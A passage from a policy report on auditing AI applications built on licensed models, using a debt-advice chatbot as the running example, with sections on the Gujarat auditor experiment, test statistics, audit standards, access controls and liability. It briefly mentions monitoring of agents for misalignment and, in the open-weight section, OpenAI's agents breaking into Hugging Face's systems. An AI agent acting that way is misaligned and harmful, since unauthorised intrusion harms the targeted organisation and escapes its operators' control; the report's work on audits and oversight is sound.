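| International organisation | Distant from any one company or government | Probably the slowest, since member states must agree on methods | Good for common test methods, poor on national debt law |

A government agency also has authority in only one country, and other countries may not accept its judgement. This matters to a provider with developers around the world.

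Private firms are the realistic choice for a provider that wants to start now, because they already sell similar audits. But someone other than the developer could choose the firm, pay it and check its work. An industry body could do this without employing its own auditors.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that may pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row and can lose their certification for a false report. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably reporting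 some measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
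- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

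Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously low reading. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for them.

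Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firms that shaded their reports for a paying client reported more truthfully when the client could not choose or pay them. A provider can't solve this problem by approving only reputable firms, since Gujarat also had a list of certified auditors.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If a provider added only repeat checks, an auditor could still win business with a reputation for leniency. If it only assigned auditors at random, the auditors might skimp on the work unless the fee covered it. If it only raised the fee, a developer could still bribe the auditor.

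### How far the result applies to software

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. The debt-advice company would create much the same conflict of interest, since it wants a favourable report and could hire a different auditor next year. The study's checks would be harder to apply to a chatbot, though. A pollution reading is a number that a second team can measure again, but only some findings about a chatbot can be rechecked this way, such as whether it offers a crisis line when someone threatens suicide. These may even be easier to check than pollution, because the checker can rerun the tests on a saved copy of the same version.

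Other findings depend on judgement. Two honest specialists may disagree about whether an explanation of insolvency suited a particular client. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the checker, they might learn to guess what the checker would write. A provider should therefore link pay only to findings that someone else can reproduce, and ask a small panel to review a sample of the rest.

Gujarat's auditors mostly knew how to measure pollution, so their main failing was dishonesty. An honest auditor of a chatbot may still miss a serious fault because nobody has thought to look for it. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, and would make it worse if the debt-advice company got an auditor who specialised in medical software. The draw should include only auditors who know the field. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, but a model provider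 might struggle to find three that understood debt advice.

The provider also earns money from the chatbot, so it should not run the draw or the repeat checks. An industry body could collect the fees, assign the auditors and hire the checkers. If repeating an audit in full cost as much as the original $20,000, checking one audit in five would add an average of $4,000 to the cost of each. Rerunning only the behavioural tests would cost less.

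This would be better than the arrangement in the term sheet. Until there are enough auditors for a draw, the provider could let the company choose from the list but add repeat checks, although the researchers' argument implies that these would help much less on their own.

### The audit step by step

Mökander and colleagues divide an application audit into a functionality audit and an impact audit. The functionality audit assesses whether the product's purpose is lawful, ethical and consistent with the uses and limits of the underlying model. The impact audit examines how the product's outputs affect people, without considering its purpose or design.

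They think an application auditor can usually manage with little access. Black-box access, which lets the auditor send inputs and see the outputs without looking inside the system, is often enough. NTIA, a US government agency, likewise accepts in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to show unlawful discrimination, but adds that other questions need more access. An auditor of the debt-advice chatbot would rarely need the model's parameters. But much of the application lies outside the model, and black-box tests can't cover all of it.

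| Step | Evidence | Access | What black-box tests miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legality | Adverts, licences and contracts with partners | Documents and staff | Whether the company has the legal permissions it needs |
| Fit with the model's limits | The provider's model documentation, and the chatbot's instructions and tool settings | The developer's configuration, and a record of how the chatbot produced each answer | Whether a correct sum came from the budget calculator or the model's guess |
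| Behaviour | Test conversations | A test copy and the live service | Hidden differences between the two |
| Effects on groups of users | Pilot or live conversations, interviews and complaints | Logs with names removed, and clients who agree to talk | What clients did after the conversation |
| Monitoring plan | Alert rules, staff rotas and past incidents | Internal systems and staff | Whether anyone acts on an alert |
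| Report | Results and working papers from every earlier step | Everything above | Causes of the faults found |
| Remediation | The changes made and new test results | The corrected version | Whether the developer removed the cause or only blocked the test question |

The contract must secure this access before the audit begins.

#### Purpose, legality and fit

The auditor should start by comparing what the company says the chatbot is for with how it advertises the chatbot and earns money from it. If the company earned a commission on each new loan a client took out, the auditor would have reason to look closely at any advice to borrow. If the purpose is unlawful, the audit can stop there. Mökander and colleagues point out that such a product should not be on the market, however well the model performs.

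Next, the auditor checks that the chatbot handles each model limit listed in the provider's documentation. If the limits include weak arithmetic, a few correct budgets prove little, so the auditor should check the records to see whether the chatbot sent the figures to the calculator every time. The auditor should also look for exaggerated claims, such as an advert that promises "expert advice" when no adviser sees most of the answers. If the provider hasn't documented the model's limits, the auditor should say so in the report and test for the obvious ones.

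#### Behaviour and effects

Some tests should try to make the chatbot fail, for example by asking it to help hide money from a creditor. Other tests should resemble ordinary conversations, so that the auditor can estimate how often clients get bad advice. The auditor also needs to test what happens outside the chat window. It could pose as a distressed client late on a Sunday and see whether a human adviser answers.

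A developer might give the auditor a better version of the application than the one clients use. Similarly, plants in Gujarat knew in advance when auditors would come, so they could have run their pollution controls harder that day. The auditor should therefore compare the test copy's settings with those of the live service and send some questions through the public website without identifying itself.

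The impact audit tests whether some people fare worse than others. An auditor could describe the same debts to the chatbot in fluent and broken English and compare the advice. The auditor could also change an imaginary client's location from England to Scotland, where insolvency law differs, and check that the answer changes. Interviews may reveal problems that the transcripts don't, such as a client who accepted an explanation without understanding it.

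The later effects of the chatbot's advice are hard to trace. A client might follow its advice to pay a credit card bill before the rent, then lose their home six months later. The auditor has to rely on simulations and the supervised pilot before launch. It can follow up with some clients afterwards, but may need sensitive information about them. NTIA gives the example of testing loan recommendations for discrimination, which may require applicants' personal data. If the debt-advice company doesn't record its clients' ethnicity or disabilities, the auditor should report that it could not fully test for differences between those groups.

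#### Monitoring, report and remediation

The auditor should test the company's monitoring plan instead of only reading it. For example, the auditor could plant a dangerous answer in the test copy and time how long someone takes to notice it and switch off the faulty function. Mökander and colleagues also describe oversight programs that raise an alert or intervene when outputs exceed set limits. These programs need testing too, since they may miss the same faults as the chatbot's own filter.

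The report should state which version the auditor tested, how it chose the tests, what it found and what it could not examine. A single overall score would be a mistake, because high marks for grammar and budgeting could hide a failure to respond to threats of suicide. Mökander and colleagues recommend publishing at least a summary. A public registry of summaries would let a housing charity check, before putting the chatbot on its website, that an audit took place.

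After the company corrects a fault, the auditor should repeat the failed test and add new ones like it. Otherwise the company could block one phrase about payday loans while the chatbot still recommends them when the client uses different words. The auditor can suggest a correction but should not build it, because the auditor would then be judging its own work.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 independent test conversations and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

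(1 − p)^3,000

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. At any higher failure rate, the auditor would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.1%. After n tests with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million conversations would contain about 1,000 serious failures. The true number may be much lower, but the clean result can't rule out 1,000. To lower the bound to ten per million, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean tests. For rare but terrible failures, the auditor therefore has to examine the design too, for example by checking that a separate safeguard shows the crisis line even if the model gives the wrong answer.

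The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. An auditor might write 100 scenarios and reword each one 30 times to reach 3,000. If the chatbot handles every rewording of a scenario the same way, the 3,000 tests provide no more information than 100 would, and the upper bound is about 3%.

Someone also has to check the conversations for failures. A specialist who spent five minutes reading each of the 3,000 conversations would need 250 hours, which at $80 an hour would use up the whole $20,000 fee. The auditor will probably have another language model grade most of the conversations and ask a specialist to check a sample. If the grader misses half of the serious failures, the upper bound on their rate doubles to 0.2%.

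#### Why the tests must resemble real use

A failure rate from tests applies only to conversations like the ones the auditor tested. Staff who write test questions tend to use complete sentences and ask for one thing at a time. A real client may paste in half a letter from a bailiff, mention a sick child and return to the subject of rent 20 messages later. A chatbot could therefore pass every test the staff write and still fail many clients.

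A random sample may include too few clients in crisis to show how often the application fails them. If 2% of conversations involve someone in crisis, a random sample of 3,000 would include only about 60 such conversations. Even if the application passed all 60 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate for that group would be about 5%. The auditor should therefore test far more crisis conversations than a random sample would contain, report their failure rate separately, and adjust for the extra tests when estimating the overall rate.

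Transcripts from the supervised pilot are a good source of realistic tests, although its 300 clients will not cover every situation. After launch, the auditor can use real conversations, and it should update the mix of tests if the company starts advertising to a different group.

Auditors need to treat deliberate attacks separately from ordinary questions. Few clients will try to break the chatbot, so if 30 out of 1,000 attempts succeed, that doesn't mean 3% of clients will get dangerous advice. And a chatbot that resists every attack may still give bad advice to people who ask ordinary questions.

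### Standards an auditor could use

No general standard covers everything the debt-advice chatbot needs, but several cover parts of it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It does not test how an AI agent (a system that can take actions for its user) behaves, as Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives no direct evidence about the quality of a chatbot's advice.

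The main advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 is that its certifiers have to follow rules of their own. According to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies against the standard. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) lists impartiality, conflicts of interest and auditors' technical competence among its topics.

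AIUC-1 comes much closer to testing behaviour. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched this standard for AI agents in 2025. Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally accredited to use it, says that auditors must review an agent's code, settings and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it is certified. LatticeFlow's published version of the standard requires qualified third parties to test for harmful outputs, including high-risk advice, at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* gives the same interval for tests of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

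These tests would be useful for the debt-advice chatbot, but Zeltser warns that a company can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and social effects with documents alone. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which product, tools and data the certificate covers. A buyer might assume that the certificate covers the whole chatbot when the auditor examined only the budget calculator.

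AIUC also has several conflicts of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a process in which AIUC's team helps a company find and fix gaps before the full audit. AIUC may therefore test safeguards it helped choose. And the company being certified chooses the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules.

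AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. This is a fair point about losses that lead to claims, but it is less convincing for debt advice, where a client who followed a bad suggestion may never realise it was bad and so never make a claim.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) are for auditors of companies that build applications on models. Under the sections on auditing and application security, the auditor mostly confirms that other people have done the work, for example by checking that the company runs regular simulated attacks, records the results and makes improvements in response. Some instructions, such as verifying that output filters are effective, could justify new tests, but an auditor could satisfy much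 of the guidance by inspecting records.

The guidelines are more useful for remediation. They ask auditors to check that each finding has a documented plan, a named owner, a current status and proof of completion, and that someone has verified the correction after release.

For the debt-advice chatbot, the provider could accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of good management and use the quarterly tests from AIUC-1. It would still have to write criteria for the advice itself, preferably with experienced debt advisers. It should include concrete cases in the criteria, such as a client who can pay either the rent or a credit card bill but not both, and specify which answers would count as serious faults.

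### Finding enough qualified auditors

Several established firms have begun to offer AI audits. Schellman describes itself as the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 and the first ISO 42001 certifier accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body. BSI advertises its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as a mixture of adversarial tests and a structured audit. The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies list an AIUC-1 certificate in its public registry, which makes it easier for buyers to check.

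Accreditation in security or AI management does not show that a firm can judge debt advice. Mökander and colleagues expect application auditors to need expertise in the relevant field. A testing firm could, for instance, hire a debt adviser to write the hardest cases and grade the answers. The adviser should not receive referrals from the company being audited or work for one of its competitors.

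There could still be too few auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance says that the AIUC-1 process usually takes four to eight weeks. A team that spent six weeks on each audit and handled one application at a time would complete eight or nine a year, so a provider that wanted 500 audits a year would need nearly 60 teams. Providers would be wise to begin with the most dangerous applications and set later deadlines for the rest, announced in advance so that audit firms have time to train people.

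#### California's register of auditors

In September 2026, California passed a law to regulate some AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

The law covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It probably wouldn't cover an audit required only by a model provider's contract, unless the auditor also checked compliance with Californian law. The British debt-advice company's auditor might therefore never have to register.

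The law's independence rules are still a useful model for a provider's list of approved auditors. An auditor may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not evaluate work that it substantially designed or carried out for the client. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An audit firm may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months in a position with significant responsibility for the matter under audit.

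Auditors must also give the client a report that states the audit's scope, results, supporting evidence and limits, including any important gaps in their access. They must keep their records for at least 10 years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants and their firms may follow their own professional standards instead of the law's specific rules on independence and reports.

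Registration will not prove that an auditor is any good. The law requires audit teams to have the necessary skills, but it doesn't make them pass an exam, and the register must include a statement that California does not endorse the auditors on it. The law also allows independent auditors to accept reasonable payment from their clients, and it does not stop clients from choosing their own auditors. A registered auditor could therefore have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat.

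CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a related bill, SB 813, on the same day. It creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems and models. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law takes effect on 1 January and requires these organisations to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. They could eventually add to the supply of application auditors if they are willing to examine products as small as a debt-advice chatbot.

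## Enforcing the terms after launch

Suppose the debt-advice chatbot passes its first audit and opens to the public. The provider now has to notice if the company replaces the model, removes the human advisers or misses its next audit. The provider can build some of these checks into how it grants access, so they don't depend on someone remembering the contract.

### Building the contract into the access settings

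The company's software identifies itself with an API key, a secret code that it sends with every request. If the chatbot shares a key with an internal email tool, the provider can't easily tell which requests come from the audited application, and it can't suspend one product without the other. Each application should have its own key. OpenAI has a similar rule for security work. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for Daybreak Blue applies only to a particular person or service, project and model.

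Separate keys don't stop the company from running the chatbot on the email tool's key, so the provider should look for traffic like the chatbot's on the account's other keys. Applications spread over several accounts are harder to find. In *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a developer suggested that OpenAI could notice one network address sending requests with many keys. But that can also happen when customers of a legitimate product supply their own keys, so the provider should ask for an explanation before it penalises anyone.

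Shevlane lists quotas among the controls available to a provider that hosts its model, and a low quota suits the pilot. If 300 clients each send 20 messages a week and each message takes one request, the chatbot needs 6,000 requests a week. The provider could set the limit at 8,000 until it receives the auditor's report, which would prevent the company from opening the chatbot to thousands of people without telling the provider. But the provider can't tell from the number of requests whether an adviser approved each answer.

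The permission should also expire on the date the next audit report is due, unless the provider has recorded an extension. The provider should send reminders well before then. If the company misses the date, the chatbot could return to the pilot's terms instead of shutting down.

The company has to report material changes, but the provider can prevent or detect some of them itself. It can restrict the company's key to the model version that the auditor tested. It can also store a fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the chatbot's fixed instructions and list of tools that changes if anyone edits them. Even correcting a spelling mistake would change the fingerprint, so if it doesn't match, the provider should only ask the company what changed.

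If something goes wrong, the provider should start with the mildest measure that protects clients. For an unexplained change, it could ask the company to explain by a deadline, then lower the quota, and suspend public access only if the company still doesn't answer. For a chatbot that tells people to stop paying their rent, it should switch off the advice at once and investigate afterwards. Under the contract, disputes about audit findings go to a second auditor, but disputes about monitoring need a faster route. A member of the provider's staff who didn't make the original decision could review it within a day.

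### OpenAI's warnings and cut-offs

OpenAI already responds to dangerous requests in stages. It classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. In late November 2026 OpenAI still described these steps for GPT-5, but its sample code used a newer model, so developers using later models may want to check whether the same steps apply.

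Developers can make it less likely that one person's misuse cuts off everyone by sending a safety identifier with each request, a code that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. Its *Safety best practices* tells developers to hash a username or email address, which turns it into a code that doesn't identify the person to OpenAI. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can send a session ID instead.

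If OpenAI suspects one user of breaking its policies, it may delay that person's answers while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user has broken them, it blocks that user's identifier from its models, and it says it currently can't unblock identifiers. The debt-advice company would therefore need to offer a wrongly blocked client another way to get help, such as its phone line. OpenAI also tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which would be difficult for a chatbot that people can use without logging in.

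OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity when it detects suspicious activity. If an organisation doesn't send identifiers for its users, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. If it does, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The restriction appears to last seven days, since OpenAI tells developers to contact support if they need access back sooner.

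The debt-advice company should send identifiers, but this process wouldn't protect its clients from bad advice. OpenAI says it currently restricts or blocks identifiers over suspicious biological or chemical activity. A chatbot that recommended a payday loan to every client would be unlikely to set off these checks or the cybersecurity ones. A provider that makes access conditional on audits would need its own triggers, such as a missed report or a sudden rise in complaints.

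Developers also need enough time and information to respond to a warning. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, the developer of an app with thousands of public users expected to need more than 14 days to identify the problem, fix it and release an update. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another developer complained that OpenAI's reply to an appeal didn't identify the prompt that had caused the warning, the rule it broke or what to avoid in future. These are only two people's accounts, but an honest developer can't fix a problem without knowing what it is. A provider has a better reason to withhold the details from someone it suspects of deceit, who could use them to avoid detection.

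### What the provider can learn from API traffic

| What the provider receives | What it could infer | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's fixed instructions | Whether the company has loosened the limits that the auditor checked | What the website and adverts promise clients |
| Clients' messages and the model's answers | Which problems are common, and whether some answers are plainly dangerous | Whether the company's software changed an answer, or whether the client followed it |
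| The model's requests to use tools | Whether the model asked for the budget calculator | Whether the company's payment software did what the model asked |
| The number and timing of requests | Whether use has grown beyond the pilot | How many people use the chatbot, unless the company sends identifiers |
| The model's attempts to hand a client over | How often the chatbot tries to reach an adviser | Whether an adviser answers |

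If the company sends half its conversations to a rival provider's model, the provider sees only the other half. Options like Zero Data Retention also make it harder for the provider to study patterns that develop over months.

Monitoring can also come too late. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the company checks whether an AI agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly in consequential tasks, such as transferring sensitive data. It can stop some conversations, but the agent may already have acted. If the debt-advice chatbot could set up payments, asking a person to approve each one would protect clients better than an alert afterwards. OpenAI doesn't apply this system to requests sent through Chat Completions, one of its interfaces for developers. It warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that the alerts aren't a complete audit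 history, so an auditor shouldn't take a lack of alerts as proof that nothing went wrong.

Between audits, the provider therefore needs evidence from outside the API. OpenAI advises developers to give users an easy way to report problems and to have a person monitor the reports. The debt-advice company could send the provider monthly counts of complaints and of distressed clients who waited too long for an adviser.

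The auditor could also test the public website every month without announcing it. In 50 independent, realistic conversations, it has a 92% chance of encountering a fault that affects 5% of conversations, but only about a 40% chance of encountering one that affects 1%. After six months and 300 conversations, the chance of encountering the rarer fault rises to 95%.

### Facebook before and after Cambridge Analytica

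Meta now claims wide rights to audit outside developers, but it did little to check them when it was called Facebook. In March 2018, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of these people had never taken the quiz, but Facebook had let apps collect data about the friends of people who used them. Facebook had learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had the data, and accepted written assurances that the recipients had deleted it.

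The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleged that Facebook generally didn't vet developers, who only had to tick a box agreeing to its policies. Facebook used software to check that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but didn't review the policy itself. According to the complaint, Facebook also routinely granted access to data without checking whether the app needed it, although its own rules limited apps to necessary data.

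Facebook could have checked all of this before it released any data. It could also have acted on its own server records. In a 2013 audit, it found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. But it let existing apps keep collecting data about users' friends until April 2015, and privately let more than two dozen developers continue after that.

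The government also alleged that money affected enforcement. In 2013, Facebook considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking those that spent more to confirm that they needed the data. Facebook didn't tell the independent assessor of its privacy programme that it considered a developer's financial value when punishing violations. An auditor who examines a model provider should therefore ask to see its enforcement decisions, including decisions not to act.

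After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook investigated how outside developers had used its data. It couldn't trace most of the data, partly because it had no organised system for tracking it. In September 2019, it announced it had banned 400 developers. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC should investigate app developers banned by Facebook* (2019), Jules Polonetsky warned that some of them could still be keeping or selling the data. Similarly, cutting off a debt-advice chatbot's access to a language model doesn't help clients who have already followed the chatbot's advice, so the company providing the model needs records that let it find and warn them.

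#### What regulators required

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its policies. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the case, so the government never had to prove its allegations at trial.

A new FTC order followed in 2020. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, developers of outside consumer apps that receive users' data must certify every year that they comply with Facebook's terms. Facebook must cut off any developer that fails to certify, unless the developer corrects the failure within 30 days at most. Facebook must also monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, and through audits or other tests at least once a year. It must base penalties solely on the violation's severity, nature and impact,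 the developer's malice or past violations, and the law. This limit on penalties would be useful for a model provider, which might otherwise be tempted to forgive its largest customers.

Facebook also had trouble enforcing an expiry date. In 2018, it promised that an app would lose access to new private data about anyone who hadn't used it for 90 days. One of its engineers wrote that the team had made two years' worth of changes in about three weeks. But the software checked for inactivity only in the user whose access token the app was using, so an app could still use an active user's token to get data about a friend who had stopped using it.

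Facebook found the mistake in June 2020, more than two years after introducing the limit, and reported it to the FTC. According to the FTC, the mistake affected 17.4 million users. For most of them, apps requested only details that rarely change, such as a birthday, but for 1.6 million, apps requested information such as photos, posts or friends lists. Courthouse News reports that the FTC cited this failure when it accused Meta of violating its privacy agreement.

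A model provider could make the same kind of mistake if it blocked an expired application's main key but not its access through a cloud platform. Before relying on expiry dates, the provider should let a test application expire and try every route the application could use to reach the model.

### Careless, changed and deceptive developers

An audit condition works best against carelessness. The debt-advice company may never have tested what the chatbot says to someone who mentions suicide. Once the auditor finds that the chatbot responds badly, the company will probably want to fix it, so the provider may only need to set a deadline and require a retest.

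It is harder to enforce the terms when a developer has changed the product since the audit. For example, a company might end its weekend adviser service to save money without realising that the service was a safeguard. Unannounced tests might reveal the change, but the company would be more likely to report it if the model provider penalised unreported changes more heavily than reported ones.

A deceptive developer might lie about the application's purpose or show the auditor a safer version. Unannounced tests and a comparison with API traffic will catch some of these developers, but not all. The audit could even make the rest more dangerous, because clients may trust a product that has passed it. A provider that discovers fraud should preserve the evidence and consider reporting it to the authorities. Polonetsky made a similar argument about Facebook's developers. He feared they would see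 no legal risk in misusing data if regulators did not pursue them.

Sometimes an end user causes the harm, for example by using the chatbot to write threatening letters to someone who owes them money. The auditor can test whether the chatbot refuses and whether the company can trace the user, but no audit will prevent every attempt. The company or the provider should block that user and leave the other clients' access alone, unless the same fault lets many people misuse the chatbot.

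An audit condition can't help if there is no downstream application to audit. A spammer might use the provider's own chat product, or send requests to the API from a private script. In either case, the provider has to rely on the model's safeguards, its own monitoring and checks on who its customers are.

### When stopped applications move to another model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit 1,000 applications, 50 of them harmful. The audit stops 40 of the harmful ones and wrongly holds back 95 of the 950 sound ones. If the developers of half of those 40 switch to another model, the audit prevents only 20 harmful applications. The other 30 still reach the public, 20 through another model and 10 because the auditors missed them.

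The provider has held back almost five sound applications for every harmful one it has prevented. Some of the sound ones would move to a rival, so the provider would lose customers but those applications' users would lose less. A count of applications doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Preventing 20 harmful applications could be well worth holding back the sound ones if each of the 20 would have misled thousands of people.

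The applications that move may become more harmful, because the new model could have weaker safeguards. Let m be the share of the 40 that move, and let k be the harm each causes on the new model compared with the old one. If all 40 would have been equally harmful on the old model, the audit prevents as much harm as stopping this many of them completely:

40 × (1 − m·k)

With m = 0.5 and k = 1, the result is 20. If the applications do 50% more harm on the new model, the result falls to 10. If they do twice as much harm, the audit prevents no harm overall.

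The result improves if developers take time to move. If each of the 20 developers needs three months, their applications operate for only nine months of the first year. With k = 1, this adds the equivalent of five applications stopped for a full year, for a total of 25.

Deceptive developers will probably be overrepresented in the half that moves to another model, because they have more reason to leave. A careless developer may prefer a week of corrections to rebuilding the product. The remaining harm could therefore come disproportionately from the worst developers. A provider could estimate how many had moved by checking which applications were on the market six months after it refused them.

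### Open-weight models

Even if every provider required audits, a developer could avoid them by switching to an open-weight model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its index of general capability, the average gap was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

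Open models may lag by more than Epoch AI estimates. *How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be nearer eight months. The lag also varies by field, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

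For debt advice, using a model a few months behind the newest makes little difference, because an older model can give bad advice too. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. A debt-advice company that failed its audit could probably build much the same chatbot on GLM-5.2. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison, but this is weak evidence of how it would treat a distressed client.

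The lag matters more for dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that organisations with access to the best closed models can use the time to prepare, before similar cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A bank, for example, could find and repair flaws in its software. But they may not have long, as AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

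Other safety rules may not cover open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones. Restricting open models would also hamper defenders who use them. The AI company Hugging Face, for example, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

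Switching models also takes work, even if the new model is free to download. The debt-advice company would have to rewrite its instructions, rebuild its safeguards, arrange hosting and test the chatbot again. A determined attacker may accept this effort, but a small company may prefer to fix the fault. The provider can encourage this by explaining findings clearly and retesting fixes quickly, so that passing the audit takes less time than switching.

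## Legal duties and liability

A provider doesn't need to go to court before cutting off a developer that refuses an audit. The law matters if the developer says it never agreed to an audit, or if someone sues over harm from an application that passed one. Some providers may fear that demanding audits will make them easier to sue.

### Whether the condition binds the developer

Developers usually accept a provider's terms by clicking a button when they open an account. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that most American courts also enforce terms that nobody clicked on, if the site gave reasonable notice through a conspicuous link. A provider of API access can easily meet that standard.

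A provider may need to do more than link to a costly or surprising term. In the English case Interfoto v Stiletto, an advertising agency returned 47 photographic transparencies two weeks late, and the picture library billed the agency £3,783.50 under a clause in its printed conditions. The Court of Appeal greatly reduced the bill because the library hadn't drawn enough attention to such an onerous clause. A provider that expects the debt-advice company to buy a $20,000 audit should point out this requirement separately before the company signs up.

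A provider may also want to add the audit condition to existing contracts. In Douglas v. U.S. District Court (2007), an American appeals court held that a telephone company could not bind a customer to new terms by posting them on its website without telling him. A provider should therefore email its developers about the change, give them time to find an auditor and let them leave if they object.

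Rules against unfair standard terms mostly protect consumers, but in Britain the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also protects businesses that deal on the other side's standard terms. A supplier can't rely on such terms to provide something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, or nothing at all, unless the terms are reasonable. An audit condition announced a year ahead and limited to dangerous applications would probably pass this test. A power to demand an audit of anyone at any price, and to suspend access in the meantime, might fail it. The Act normally wouldn't apply if the contract chose Irish law, as Anthropic's does for British customers. For the United States, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) considers reforms that would void problematic terms and penalise companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones.

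If the company breaks a binding promise to undergo audits, a court could award damages or, in principle, order the company to admit an auditor. The provider would rarely need either remedy when it can suspend access, but it must have a contractual right to do so, because otherwise the suspension would itself breach the contract.

The chatbot's clients are not parties to this contract. Under English law, they can enforce the audit promise only if the contract says so or is meant to benefit them. The provider and the company can exclude that right. The provider can't sue a client for breaking its terms unless the client has separately agreed to them.

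### Which doubts about AI terms matter here

Henderson and Lemley argue that many AI companies' terms of use may be unenforceable in the United States. They point out that, at the time of writing, model creators had suspended some accounts, but none had tried to enforce such terms through financial penalties or court orders.

Their main doubt is about copyright. A software licence gets much of its force from the licensor's power to withdraw permission to use copyrighted material. But a model's parameters may be purely functional, and its outputs probably have no copyright owner, so there may be no copyright to license. This is a serious problem for an audit duty in an open-weight licence, but it hardly affects an audit condition on live access, because the provider is selling the use of its servers and can stop serving requests whether or not it owns a copyright.

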